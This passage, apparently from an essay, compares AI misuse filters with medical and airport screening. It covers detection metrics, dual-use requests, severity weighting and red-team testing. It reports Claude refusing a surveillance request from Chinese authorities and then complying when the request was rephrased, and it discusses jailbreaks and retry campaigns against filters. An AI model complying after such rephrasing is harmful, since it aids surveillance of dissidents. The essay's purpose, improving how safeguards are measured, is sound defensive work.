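Feleke and colleagues think that testing favoured these parasites, because patients who tested positive got treatment, while infected patients who tested negative could go on spreading the infection. The cause isn't settled, though, and *Low Prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum Histidine-Rich Protein 2 and 3 Gene Deletions* notes that such parasites have also become dominant in places where HRP2 tests weren't widely used.

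Two parts of the public health response would suit AI filters. Feleke and colleagues found the missed infections by adding a test for a different protein, and a company could check its classifier with a detector built in another way. The World Health Organization also decided in advance when countries should act. It recommends that they switch tests once the deletion causes at least 5% of results to be falsely negative, as *Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletions* explains. But an AI company would have to react much faster, because a jailbreak can spread in days. Ethiopia introduced rapid tests in 2004, and the survey began in 2017.

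### When the correct verdict is disputed

An airport officer can open a bag and confirm that it contains a gun, but a reviewer who reads a question about viruses or hacking may not be able to tell whether it is harmful, because that can depend on who is asking. In a post about Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic classes penetration testing, in which specialists break into a system to find its weaknesses, as "high-risk dual use". The work is legitimate with the owner's permission and may be a crime without it, and the filter usually can't verify that permission from the request.

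Suppose a filter flags 95 of 100 clearly harmful requests and 30 of 100 dual-use ones. If reviewers count dual-use requests as harmful, the detection rate is 125 / 200, or 62.5%, and every flag is correct. If they count them as harmless, the detection rate is 95%, but 30 of the 125 flags are false alarms. The filter flagged the same requests in both cases. Reporting dual-use requests separately avoids having to classify them as either harmful or harmless.

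Some harm can't be seen in any single conversation. Anthropic found a network of dating apps that used more than 4,700 Claude-powered personas to talk to at least 25,000 people over two weeks, while advertising the service as fully human. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign of the deception or the scheme to profit from it. Reviewers labelling conversations one at a time would have marked nearly all of them harmless, so a filter that let them through would have scored well. Reviewers could have recognised the fraud only by looking at the whole account.

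Even with context, experts may disagree about what counts as a miss. Two researchers used Claude for work on toxins that could have led to medicines or weapons. The biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, and doesn't claim that the researchers intended harm. Letting the work through was correct under the classifier's rules, but it may look like a miss to someone worried about new toxins.

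Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably infer intent in such technical fields, and that the company should offer the most advanced biology capabilities only to trusted users. This would move part of the measurement problem to the vetting process, which can wrongly admit or reject people.

Clinics face a similar difficulty with overdiagnosis, since a tissue sample can't show whether a cancer would ever have made the patient ill.

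### Investigations in place of a registry

AI companies have no equivalent of the registries that reveal interval cancers. The nearest substitute is investigating misuse after the fact, as in Anthropic's September report.

The report does describe misuse that the safeguards missed. Police and security bodies in China used Claude to monitor dissidents and people likely to file official complaints. In one case Claude refused a request but complied when the user rephrased it, and in another it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

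These cases show that the filter missed some activity, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they aren't a representative sample, and nobody knows how many similar operations it never found. Where investigators look also depends on what they already suspect. They discovered the virology platform after the biology classifier had blocked a request. Following up on blocked requests is a good way to find other activity by people the filter has caught at least once, but it is unlikely to find anyone the filter has never flagged. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search didn't cover users with no visible link to such institutions.

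Anthropic has little to investigate in some cases. The virology platform sent its customers' requests through a service that didn't retain their content. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that runs on local models, so Anthropic can't see how the authorities use it.

Outside reports can fill part of the gap. In July 2026, Microsoft described attacks through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic also traced to the Russian group using Claude. Matching such reports with a company's own records is currently about the closest available substitute for a cancer registry.

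If enough of its cases match cases found by outsiders, a company could use capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, to estimate how many it had missed. Suppose the company's investigators find 40 harmful operations, outsiders find 20, and ten appear on both lists. The investigators found half of the outsiders' cases, so if the lists are independent, they probably found about half of all cases. That puts the total at about 80, of which 50 are known. The true total is higher if conspicuous operations are more likely to appear on both lists, which seems probable.

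### Weighing misses by severity

An ordinary detection rate counts a missed request for an insult the same as missed help with a weapon. Suppose a filter catches 980 of 990 minor attempts and five of ten very serious ones. Its detection rate is 98.5%, although it misses half of the attempts that matter most. A weighted version is

weighted detection rate = Σ sᵢ dᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the seriousness of attempt i, and dᵢ is 1 if the filter caught it and 0 if it didn't. If each serious attempt counts as much as 1,000 minor ones, the rate falls to about 54%.

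The weights are hard to justify precisely. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be "several times more serious" than the one below. If each level is ten times as serious as the last, level 4 is 1,000 times as serious as level 1. If each is five times as serious, level 4 is 125 times as serious as level 1, and the weighted rate in the example rises to 72%.

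A jailbreak's score can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious because no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

Clymer and colleagues go further and estimate expected damage by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt would do. This is closer to what a company wants to know, but they describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

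Reporting a separate detection rate for each level of severity avoids having to weight the levels against each other. But serious attempts are rare. If a filter catches five of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 19% to 81%, so most of the evidence about serious harm has to come from tests.

### Queues of people and queues of flags

At an airport, more careful screening makes passengers wait longer. An AI filter can screen many conversations at the same time, and more careful screening mainly requires more computing and adds a short delay. A company can reduce the delay by adding computers, which is easier than hiring and training airport officers.

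Flags still queue for human review. In the chatbot example, 250 reviewers could read about 50,000 flags a day, just under the number the classifier raises. If a change in traffic increased flags by 20%, the backlog would grow by about 10,000 a day, and after five days a new flag would wait a day for a reviewer. Reviewers can at least read the most serious flags first, whereas checkpoint officers rarely know which passenger in a line to pull forward.

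In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who read the flag the next morning could help the investigation but not prevent the theft. When measuring human review, the time from flag to action therefore matters as much as the number of flags handled.

### What carries over

Independent testing is still useful for AI filters because it corrects for testers' incentives, which depend little on what is being screened. Zenko warns that testers who feel an affinity with the defenders may unintentionally give themselves away. For AI filters, Clymer and colleagues propose paying red-teamers well for getting past the filter and making sure they hold no shares in the company. They would also keep the developer from training on the testers' prompts, except through the same patching that real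 attacks would trigger.

A company still needs to report detection and false alarms together, especially if it bans accounts. Suppose its filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations and it bans accounts after three flags. If the errors are independent, about 8% of people who have 200 harmless conversations will lose their accounts. A ban that limits attackers' retries can therefore harm ordinary users much more than a single refusal does.

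Known-answer tests also remain useful, and they avoid some disputes about intent because the tester chooses requests that experts already agree are harmful, but they need to allow for retries. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends fixing the number of attempts beforehand, then reporting both the success rate per attempt and the share of requests that succeed at least once. If a filter blocks 95% of single attempts but blocks every attempt in only 40% of 50-attempt campaigns, reporting both figures gives a customer a much better idea of the risk than reporting the first alone.

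Tracking repairs may be more urgent for AI filters than for airports, because anyone can use a published jailbreak until the company fixes the filter. Zenko quotes a GAO finding that TSA headquarters neither required airports to carry out the recommendations in its six-monthly test reports nor recorded whether they had. An AI company can avoid this by assigning someone to fix each jailbreak by a deadline, then testing the repaired filter against the original jailbreak and new variations of it. If a repair misses the deadline, Clymer and colleagues suggest restricting access to the model as a last resort.
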